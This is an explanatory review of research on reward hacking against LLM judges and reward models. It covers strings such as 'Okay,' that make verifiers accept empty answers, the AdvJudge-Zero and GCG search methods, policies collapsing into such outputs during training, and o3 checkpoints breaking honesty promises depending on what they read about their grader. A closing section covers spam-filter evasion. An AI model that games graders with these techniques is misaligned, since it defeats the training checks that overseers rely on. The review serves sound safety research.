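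If judges do solve problems themselves, letting them reason before the verdict could raise their false-positive rates, and sometimes it did. Zhao and colleagues had four open judges reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, but Llama-3-8B's rate on AIME fell from 82.0% to about 8%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a clearer pattern among small verifiers for mathematics. Those that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty or garbled text, much more so than those that gave the verdict directly. A direct verdict isn't enough by itself, because the Llama judges in the table also gave one and were still fooled. The judges that resist best, such as Multi-sub RM, were also trained for this particular job.

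All of these tests used verifiers with a reference answer. Judges that compare two answers, like NVIDIA's GenRMs, are somewhat harder to fool with an empty answer, because it has to beat a real one. But they have other weaknesses, such as position bias, where the order of the answers affects which one wins (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model that produced only nonsense scored well on several benchmarks judged by language models.

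### Searching the judge's own likely words

Blocking the ten strings would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to three of the English openers, and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. The average false-positive rate on GSM8K was 26.3%, compared with 21.5% for the original ten.

AdvJudge-Zero, which Li and colleagues developed at the security company Palo Alto Networks, needs no starting list. It takes its candidates from the judge's own predictions:

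1. The search gives the judge a prompt with the question but not the reference answer, and stops where the policy's answer would begin.
2. It keeps the 300 likeliest first tokens, extends them, and keeps 200 two-token strings, then 100 three-token strings, and so on down to five strings of seven tokens.
3. It puts each candidate where the answer belongs in the complete prompt, with the reference included, and calculates $F$.
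4. After doing this for 50 questions, it ranks the candidates by how many verdicts they flipped and how far they moved the gap.

The method takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 chip for each judge and benchmark. It uses no gradients, but it needs the judge's probabilities for hundreds of possible next tokens, which a downloaded judge provides without limit.

The method's main advantage is that its strings are likely ways for a language model to start an answer, so a policy in training could well write them by chance and be rewarded for them.

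Li and colleagues tested six open general-purpose models on four benchmarks. The false-positive rate was above 90% for 22 of the 24 pairs of judge and benchmark. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR (79.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K (69.3%). The ten hand-picked strings from Zhao and colleagues reached 99.2% on the Llama pair, so the search misses some strings that work.

These rates count a question as a success if any string in a large pool flips the verdict. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, 936 strings together reached 99.85%, while the 70 best reached 71.0% and the single best 32.7%. Across the judges and benchmarks, the median string flipped 30.3% of verdicts. That is closer to the rate a policy would get by repeating one phrase, and it is still high for a policy that does no work on the question.

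Some single strings fool judges far more often than the median string does. When the whole answer was the word "Okay" followed by a comma, Qwen3-30B accepted it on 85% of MATH questions and 87% of GSM8K questions. It accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers and at most 2% of ordinary wrong ones.

When Li and colleagues ran the search on Omni-Judge, a specialized judge, 526 strings appeared to flip verdicts, but 491 of them contained the correct answer to at least one test question, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 each worked on only one question. The team therefore tested specialized judges with strings from the six general-purpose models. On Omni-Judge, these strings reached 96% to 99.8% on the three mathematics benchmarks.

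Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B have different flaws. A judge receives its instructions, the policy's answer and the reference as one stream of text, with special markers separating the conversation's turns. If an answer contains such a marker, the judge can treat part of the answer as the beginning of its own reply. Li and colleagues took strings from unrelated model families and removed every string that contained a marker, a role name, or a word such as "answer" or "yes". The false-positive rate then fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. Ordinary text therefore fools Qwen3-30B, and a developer can't simply strip that out.

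### Replacing an answer or adding to it

In the tests described so far, the string was the entire answer, but Li and colleagues also tested adding one string to the end of a wrong answer. They made each wrong answer by taking the reference answer to a different question and wrapping it in a phrase such as "Final answer:". Without the string, the judges accepted 0% to 2% of these answers.

The table averages the results over four benchmarks. Both columns count a success if any string in the pool works.

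| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column is less precise, since most of it comes from 50 questions per benchmark, and some of its pools held fewer strings. But the drop is far too large for these differences to explain.

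Most of these judges can compare two answers well. Qwen3-4B accepted an empty string on every question, but it usually rejected a number that didn't match the reference. A simple program that rejects any submission without a final answer would probably stop most of the attacks on the Qwen and Gemma judges. It would help less with Omni-Judge, which often accepted even explicitly stated wrong answers.

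Gupta and Joshi call the replacement rates an upper bound and the append-only strings realistic. That is fair for an outsider, who has no use for an answer without content, but less fair for training. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' failed run replaced nearly all its answers with two words, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. The replacement test measures whether a policy can earn reward without attempting the task, and the append-only test measures whether a failed attempt can pass with some extra text. A judge that does well on the append-only test can still ruin a training run by rewarding replaced answers.

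### Strings that a policy would almost never write

Attackers can use gradient methods on judges too. For comparison, Li and colleagues used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which works much like HotFlip. It started from three random special characters and swapped tokens for up to 50 steps to make the judge more likely to answer YES. They repeated this until they had 70 working strings.

Li and colleagues then measured each string's perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities that a language model gives to its tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that each token had, on average, a one-in-ten chance. For each question, they took the lowest perplexity among the strings of each type. These minimums were between 1 and 100 for AdvJudge-Zero, and between a million and a hundred million for GCG.

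The effect of perplexity on a string's probability compounds with every token. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of $10^{-3}$. A policy that writes 8,000 answers during training, as Li and colleagues' policies did, would begin about eight of them with that string. If the perplexity were a million, the probability would be $10^{-18}$, and the policy would in practice never write the string or earn a reward for it.

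A developer could therefore predict little about training from a low success rate against gradient-built strings. An outsider can submit any text, so improbable strings work as well for them as probable ones. Improbable strings are also easier to catch, because a filter that flags improbable text would stop most of them, though it would let "Okay" through.

### Why the results for General-Verifier disagree

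According to Zhao and colleagues, General-Verifier, a small open model, accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues reported an acceptance rate below 4% on every benchmark for strings from other models, and described the judge as robust.

A difference in strings can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also tried the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues. Those strings scored 0.00% on MATH with the same prompt template.

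The most likely cause is a difference in how the two teams read the verdict. Under the template, General-Verifier should reason step by step and then end with "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No". Li and colleagues define the verdict by the first token and list a limit of five tokens for the judge's output. A judge that begins by reasoning would not reach its decision within five tokens, so it would count as not fooled regardless of what it would have decided. Zhao and colleagues appear to have read the final decision, since they could extract 99.8% of this judge's verdicts in a separate test. This explanation is an inference, as neither paper gives it.

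The results for two other judges support it. Omni-Judge also writes something before its verdict, and the papers' results for it differ in the same way. Zhao and colleagues got an average of 23.4% on MATH, while Li and colleagues got 0.01% with the same strings. Multi-sub RM gives its verdict immediately, and both papers report results below 1% for it.

However, in a further test, Li and colleagues fooled General-Verifier on 32% of MATH questions with answers that imitated the headings of the judge's prompt. General-Verifier accepted 99% of correct answers in that test, which would be impossible if the output limit had cut off its verdicts. Li and colleagues may have allowed longer outputs there.

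The choice of string also matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a full stop on 1.3% of MATH questions and a blank space on 66.8%. Huang and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 5.9% for empty symbols and 28.5% for a pattern they called answer explanations. An average over a few strings can therefore make this judge look safe or unsafe, depending on which strings the researcher picks.

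The higher figure is the better guide for anyone planning to train with this judge. When Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the reward in five training runs, all five collapsed, and about half of the policies' outputs were false positives. When an output contained no answer, the judge generated one in its reasoning and then marked it correct.

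## When does a weak reward model ruin a training run?

Every reward model makes mistakes, but many developers who train with one still get a better policy, although Li and colleagues did not with General-Verifier. A mistake does harm only if the policy produces answers that trigger it during training and those answers earn more reward than ordinary ones.

### Measured reward and true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a policy's answers changed as its reward rose. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against one of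 the proxies and treated the gold model's score as the true quality of its answers.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which the team called overoptimization. It happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

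$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the last $d$ becomes $\log d$ and the constants change. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ (values made up for illustration). The gold score then rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero at $d = 5$. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes when the reward model picks the best of about 1,400 answers.

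The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Proxies reached higher gold scores when they were larger or trained on more pairs, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance.

More pairs help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

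$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$ or so, further drift from the starting model gains nothing and risks overoptimization. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%. The study drew its answers from an ordinary model, 600 for each prompt, so it has little bearing on the gibberish that an attacker might find.

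Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model, but the gold score at a given divergence was no better than without it. They warned that this might depend on their settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more. But in more recent work on Nemotron, NVIDIA found that larger policies exploited the reward model more. NVIDIA's result seems the better guide for today's models, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of GPT-3.

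### What a collapse looks like

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, given the correct answer, scored each attempt from 1 to 5. When the half-billion-parameter policy was trained without a penalty, its judge scores rose sharply, but its accuracy on test questions peaked early, and its answers filled up with brackets and new HTML tags.

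The table gives test accuracy after training. The rule-based reward used an ordinary program to compare the final answer with the correct one.

| Training reward | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

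The 1.5B policy lost nearly all its ability to solve these problems, although each figure for that size comes from a single run. The 0.5B policy also overoptimized, but it had much less ability to begin with and ended up better than it started.

The KL penalty helped the larger policy enormously. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, which is very valuable when a run would otherwise go far past its peak. Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, did better still. It penalizes large policy gradients, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where the researchers expect the judge to be least accurate.

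Training logs sometimes show that something has gone wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the KL divergence surged as the answers shrank to a few words. But a policy can also exploit the reward model with answers that look normal.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) set up a toy task of this kind. The policy, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, had to replace six digits according to a rule and write out the resulting twelve digits. The verifier was a program that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and at least one other digit wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending.

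After 20 rounds of training and only 320 answers, the verifier's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

The verifier paid exactly the same for a correct answer as for a copied hint, so it may seem odd that copying won so completely. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then $q$ grows whenever

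$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so each update pulls harder towards wrong answers once they make up much of what the verifier accepts. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

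In the digit task, 56.2% of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start. In simpler simulations, correctness fell from the beginning when this share, $q$, started at 50%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and rose throughout when it started at 10%. The same verifier can therefore improve or ruin a policy, depending on $q$ at the start of training.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the prompts, answers and rewards alone can always detect the problem. Two tasks can have the same verifier and differ only in which of the accepted answers are correct. Training would produce identical records for both, so a developer needs some outside information about correctness. In the digit task, the policy reached 95.2% correctness when the team checked only a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 in each run, and used the results to correct the updates.

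Other kinds of error do less damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the team could calculate exactly which features of a request had mattered. Training with a reward based on this calculation raised the explanations' average quality score from 0.731 to 0.871.

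They then trained with deliberately flawed rewards. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize extra ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features where three were enough. Its measured reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Random errors in the reward only weakened learning. A reward that scored the decision and ignored the explanation reached its maximum almost at once, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

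Using a language model as the judge did no harm in these experiments. This is encouraging, but the judge replaced only the program that read off which features an explanation cited, and the exact calculation did the rest. The padding result is more general. I think leniency in any scorer is dangerous when it concerns something the policy can easily do.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A policy can't be rewarded for a pattern that it never writes, however willing the judge is to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern by the judge's false-positive rate for it, and call the product the pattern's exposure. With $N$ answers in each training step, the expected number of rewarded answers per step is

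$$N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose a training step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 61% of the time earns about $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 = 3.1$ rewards per step. Another pattern gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of the answers, so it earns about 1.2. The second pattern would look worse in a test of the judge alone, but training would reinforce the first one more often.

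To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed to control how often a policy wrote each pattern. They took 14 patterns of empty answer from earlier studies, including a lone bracket, "Thought process:" and assurances that the answer is correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with these empty answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies this way, and varied the percentages so that each pattern appeared at a different one in each policy.

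The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three runs were controls without seeded patterns. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited if, at two checks in a row, the share of outputs that used it and passed despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

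The 12 out of 12 result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because those runs started from only three policies. The false-positive rate alone also did nearly as well as exposure at telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones across a set of runs (0.937 against 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which flaw comes first.

Lyu and colleagues ran a harder test in six further runs, seeding just two patterns and recording their predictions before training. In two of these runs, a claim of authority had a propensity of 2.1% to 2.2% and a false-positive rate of 61%, while an empty "explanation" had a propensity of 0.4% to 0.6% and a false-positive rate of 90%. The claim of authority took hold first in both, at steps 60 and 50. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first in all six runs.

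No pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded answers per step took hold first in any of the main runs. Among the seeded runs on hard problems, 12 of the 13 with a pattern above that level had an exploit, and none of the other 8 did. The team also fitted a formula for the step at which exploitation begins:

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

Here $x$ is the expected number of rewarded answers per step. In the example, $x$ is 3.1, which gives about step 88. All six two-pattern runs went wrong early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still within the range the team had recorded.

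A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One small verifier agreed with the correct labels 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had made the verifier better at grading real answers but much more likely to accept a lone bracket as correct.

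Blocking a single pattern doesn't necessarily help. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original run and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited in the original run, and the policy moved to another with delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

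But exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern fills most of the policy's answers, a second can replace it if the judge accepts the second more often and the policy still occasionally writes it. In one run, the empty explanation overtook the claim of authority 20 steps after the first exploit began. A developer who stops a run as soon as an exploit appears would see only one of the judge's flaws.

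### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step did not develop into exploits. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, 7 had an exploit only on the hard problems, and none had one only on the easy problems.

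The reason lies in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method in these runs. For each answer, GRPO takes the reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. Zhang and colleagues normalized rewards the same way when training their gibberish attacker.

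Suppose a group has eight answers and the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, giving each a reward of 1. The average reward is $q$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, and each of the others gets about −0.35. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets 0.54. An empty answer that is the only one accepted in its group therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement as one accepted alongside five others.

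In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges at first accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

There is a further effect, which may explain better why the easy runs stayed clean. A policy writes a pattern many times, and the judge rejects some of those attempts. The average advantage over all the attempts is proportional to

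$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate for the pattern. If that rate is 61% and the judge accepts 21% of answers overall, this comes to 0.98. If the judge accepts 64% overall, it is −0.06, and training slightly discourages the pattern. On easy problems, the policy does better by simply solving them.

The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but its direction makes sense. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer succeeds, so developers have a good reason to choose harder problems as the policy improves. This is awkward for them because cheating is most advantageous on those problems.

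### Seeded and unseeded runs

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because their policy rarely wrote them. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the level at which exploitation began. The three main runs without seeding had no exploits. A fourth unseeded run, against a judge known to be vulnerable, also had none, and 5 of the policy's 76,800 answers in that run matched a pattern.

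The study therefore shows what happens once a policy has a bad habit, at least for one small model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It doesn't show how often policies acquire such habits on their own. Moya and colleagues' digit task has the same limitation, because their policy had seen copied hints before training began.

Seeding isn't always necessary, though. Nobody had planted "Thought process:" in Zhao and colleagues' policy before it collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues also saw reward hacking without planted patterns, and their larger policy was the same model that Lyu and colleagues used. One likely reason for the different result is that Ackermann and colleagues' judge gave scores from 1 to 5. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw gradually if an extra bracket turns a 2 into a 3, whereas the empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' study earned nothing until they completely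 replaced a real attempt. Longer training and larger policies would also give rare patterns more chances to appear.

Newer judges are better in some respects. Lyu and colleagues tested two released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of their other strings. They didn't train against it because its exposure was so low. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly every string except a lone opening bracket, which it accepted 84.7% of the time. That flaw could still ruin a run when the seeded policy wrote brackets often enough.

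### Can a policy learn flaws by reading about them?

Publishing a judge makes it cheaper to measure how exposed a training run is to the judge's false positives before the run starts, though it doesn't change the false-positive rates themselves. For this measurement, Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sample answers from a starting policy, about 5% of what one training run produces, and 471 test problems for each pattern and judge. A developer could do the same with a closed judge, but would have to pay for every query.

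Publishing a reward model could also lead later policies to try its flaws more often, because written descriptions of those flaws can end up in the policies' training data. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on descriptions of a real reward model's flaws and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. No one appears to have done this.

Some experiments come fairly close. In coding, where tests determine the score, models became better at cheating after training on documents that described specific tricks, even though those documents made up only 1% of the training mixture.

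In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used less specific material, invented documents which said that Anthropic's model Claude often games its rewards but contained no demonstrations. Training on about 150 million tokens of this text raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and a Haiku model's from 4.1% to 7.2%. The effects became much weaker, and in some tests disappeared, after more realistic further training. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, and it used far more text than a few papers about a reward model would supply.

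In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what it has read about its grader. They gave two copies of a model opposite sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

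A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown during training.

This is good evidence that a model can use what it has read about a grader, but weaker evidence that reading makes a model cheat more, because the late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it had read anything. The documents about honesty produced most of the difference. They also described what a grader rewarded rather than a mistake in its grading.

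A policy seems unlikely to start writing a string often enough for it to take hold just because it has seen the string online. With 256 answers per step and a false-positive rate of 61%, a pattern needs to appear in about one answer in 80 to reach an exposure of 1.92 expected rewards. In Lyu and colleagues' 24 runs with the four main judges, no pattern that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples took hold. A handful of web pages would make up a far smaller share of a model's training data.

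A policy that reasons about its grader could deliberately try a flaw after reading about it once. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. But the policy would also have to work out which judge was scoring it, and the training prompt might not include that information.

### One reward model, many training runs

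If many developers use the same reward model, one flaw could affect all of their policies. The seriousness of this risk is hard to judge because nobody appears to have counted how many projects train against any given public model. Apertus shows that at least one outside developer relied on Skywork's reward model, but downloads and benchmark entries don't show how many others did.

Developers who choose different reward models can still end up with similar problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving answer length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and overconfidence. These broad biases seem to be more common across models than the odd, specific flaws that attackers find, which carried over poorly between models in Bukharin and colleagues' tests.

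Runs that share a judge can fail in different ways. Lyu and colleagues trained three differently seeded policies against the same judge, and the pattern each policy exploited first depended on what it tended to write. The danger is greatest when developers share both the judge and the starting policy. This is quite plausible among smaller developers, many of whom start with the same few open models. The policies that collapsed in the runs of Zhao, Ackermann, Moya and Lyu and their colleagues all came from the Qwen family.

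A shared reward model can also hide a problem from researchers looking for it. Aouad and colleagues used a public NVIDIA reward model as their gold standard, and Ackermann and colleagues used one from Skywork in their experiments on summaries. In both cases, the proxy learned from the gold model's choices. If the proxy learned one of the gold model's mistakes, a policy that exploited the mistake would score well on both, and the experiment would record an improvement.

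## How did spammers get past statistical filters?

Email filters that learn from examples date from the late 1990s, and spammers have been attacking them for most of the time since. Researchers worked out efficient attacks in 2004 and 2005. Spammers mostly used cruder tricks, but some also ran a popular open filter on their own servers and edited their messages until the filter let them through.

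### A score made of word weights

The most popular learned filter was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and turns the two rates into a weight:

$$w_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

A word that appears in 1% of spam and 2.2% of legitimate mail has a weight of about −0.8. The message's score is the sum of its words' weights, plus a constant for how common spam is overall:

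$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i w_i$$

The filter blocks the message if $S$ is above a cut-off. The method is called "naive" because adding the weights treats the words as independent, which they are not.

Suppose a filter scores each message by the natural logarithm of the odds that it is spam, and blocks anything above 2.2, which is odds of about 9 to 1. A message that scores 6 has odds of about 400 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then keeps the sales pitch unchanged and adds five words worth −0.8 each, which lowers the score to 2.0 and lets the message through. Each of those words is only about twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam.

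The spammer can also lower the score by misspelling words that count against the message. If one word contributes 4 of the 6 points, a misspelling that the filter has no record of also brings the score down to 2.0.

Naive Bayes gives a word the same weight in every message, so a spammer who finds a list of words that gets spam past the filter can reuse it until the filter changes. In a scalar reward model, by contrast, a word that helps one answer may hurt another.

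### Guessing which words to add

Paul Graham, who did much to popularize Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find the most innocent words in a person's mail, because these are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ for every recipient. The argument is good when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but much weaker for a filter that a whole company or email provider shares, or for a published reward model.

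Adding random words rarely got spam past at least one filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed his own attacks on POPFile, a free Bayesian filter. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He also noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said such attacks worked, while those selling Bayesian filters said they did not.

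Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had more success by adding common English words instead. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions of one short spam advertising a spyware remover. SpamBayes, one of their two target filters, sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. The table shows how many of the 1,000 versions SpamBayes rated legitimate or unsure.

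| Words added | Random words: legitimate | Random words: unsure | Common words: legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Graham-Cumming summarized this experiment as showing that 50 common words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes. But with 50 words added, SpamBayes nearly always marked the spam as unsure, and it accepted the spam as legitimate only with about 100. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version, and adding common words tended to raise the spam score it gave. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little; 735 of the versions with 100 common words still passed.

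The exact counts don't mean much, because all of these versions came from a single message with very little header information, which real filters use heavily. The difference between the two filters is more informative, because a spammer who tuned a message against SpamBayes would have gained nothing against CRM114.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) is the most careful study of the period. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up weights, but maximum entropy training fits them together to predict the labels as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail.

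They then calculated how many words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spammers already did this that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words worked, but it took at least 845 of them.

A better method was to rank words by how much more often they appear in ordinary English than in spam. The spammer doesn't need access to the filter, only samples of spam and ordinary English, which are both easy to collect. When Reuters news articles from 1987 served as the sample of ordinary English, getting spam past the naive Bayes filter took an estimated 112 added words. Against the maximum entropy filter, the best source was a list of common words from USENET discussion groups in 1992, with which it took 149.

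These are the best results for each filter, and a spammer would have to guess which source to use. The Reuters list required 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. The USENET list was safer, requiring 257 and 149 words against the two filters.

### Asking the filter

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do much better by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive. Graham-Cumming tried a simple version of this in 2004. He put random words and a remote image in each spam. The image loaded when the user opened the message, so the sender could see that it had arrived, and he used the results to train a second filter on the random words. He had to send one user 10,000 messages to find a small set of words that worked, and blocking remote images would have stopped the attack.

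That attack learns very little when nearly every test message gets blocked. Lowd and Meek solved this by first finding a message right at the cut-off:

1. Start with a legitimate message and a spam message.
2. Remove words from the legitimate message that aren't in the spam, then add words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result.
3. Keep the last two versions. They differ by one word, and one passes while the other is blocked.
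4. Add each word in a dictionary to the blocked version in turn. If the message now passes, the word is good.

In the example above, the blocked version might score 2.3. Adding any word that scores −0.2 would then bring it under the cut-off of 2.2, so a spammer can tell whether a word counts for or against a message from whether the filter blocks it.

A longer version of the attack finds the best good words by first adding bad words to the blocked message. If the spammer adds a word that raises the score by 0.5, the message scores 2.8, and only words that lower the score by more than 0.6 can get it through. Repeating this with different bad words ranks the good words roughly by how much they lower the score.

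| Method | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without access | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but much easier to beat this way. Training had given some of its features very large weights, and just one of these could move a typical blocked spam 63% of the way to the cut-off, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Forcing the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights raised the number of words needed to beat it by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

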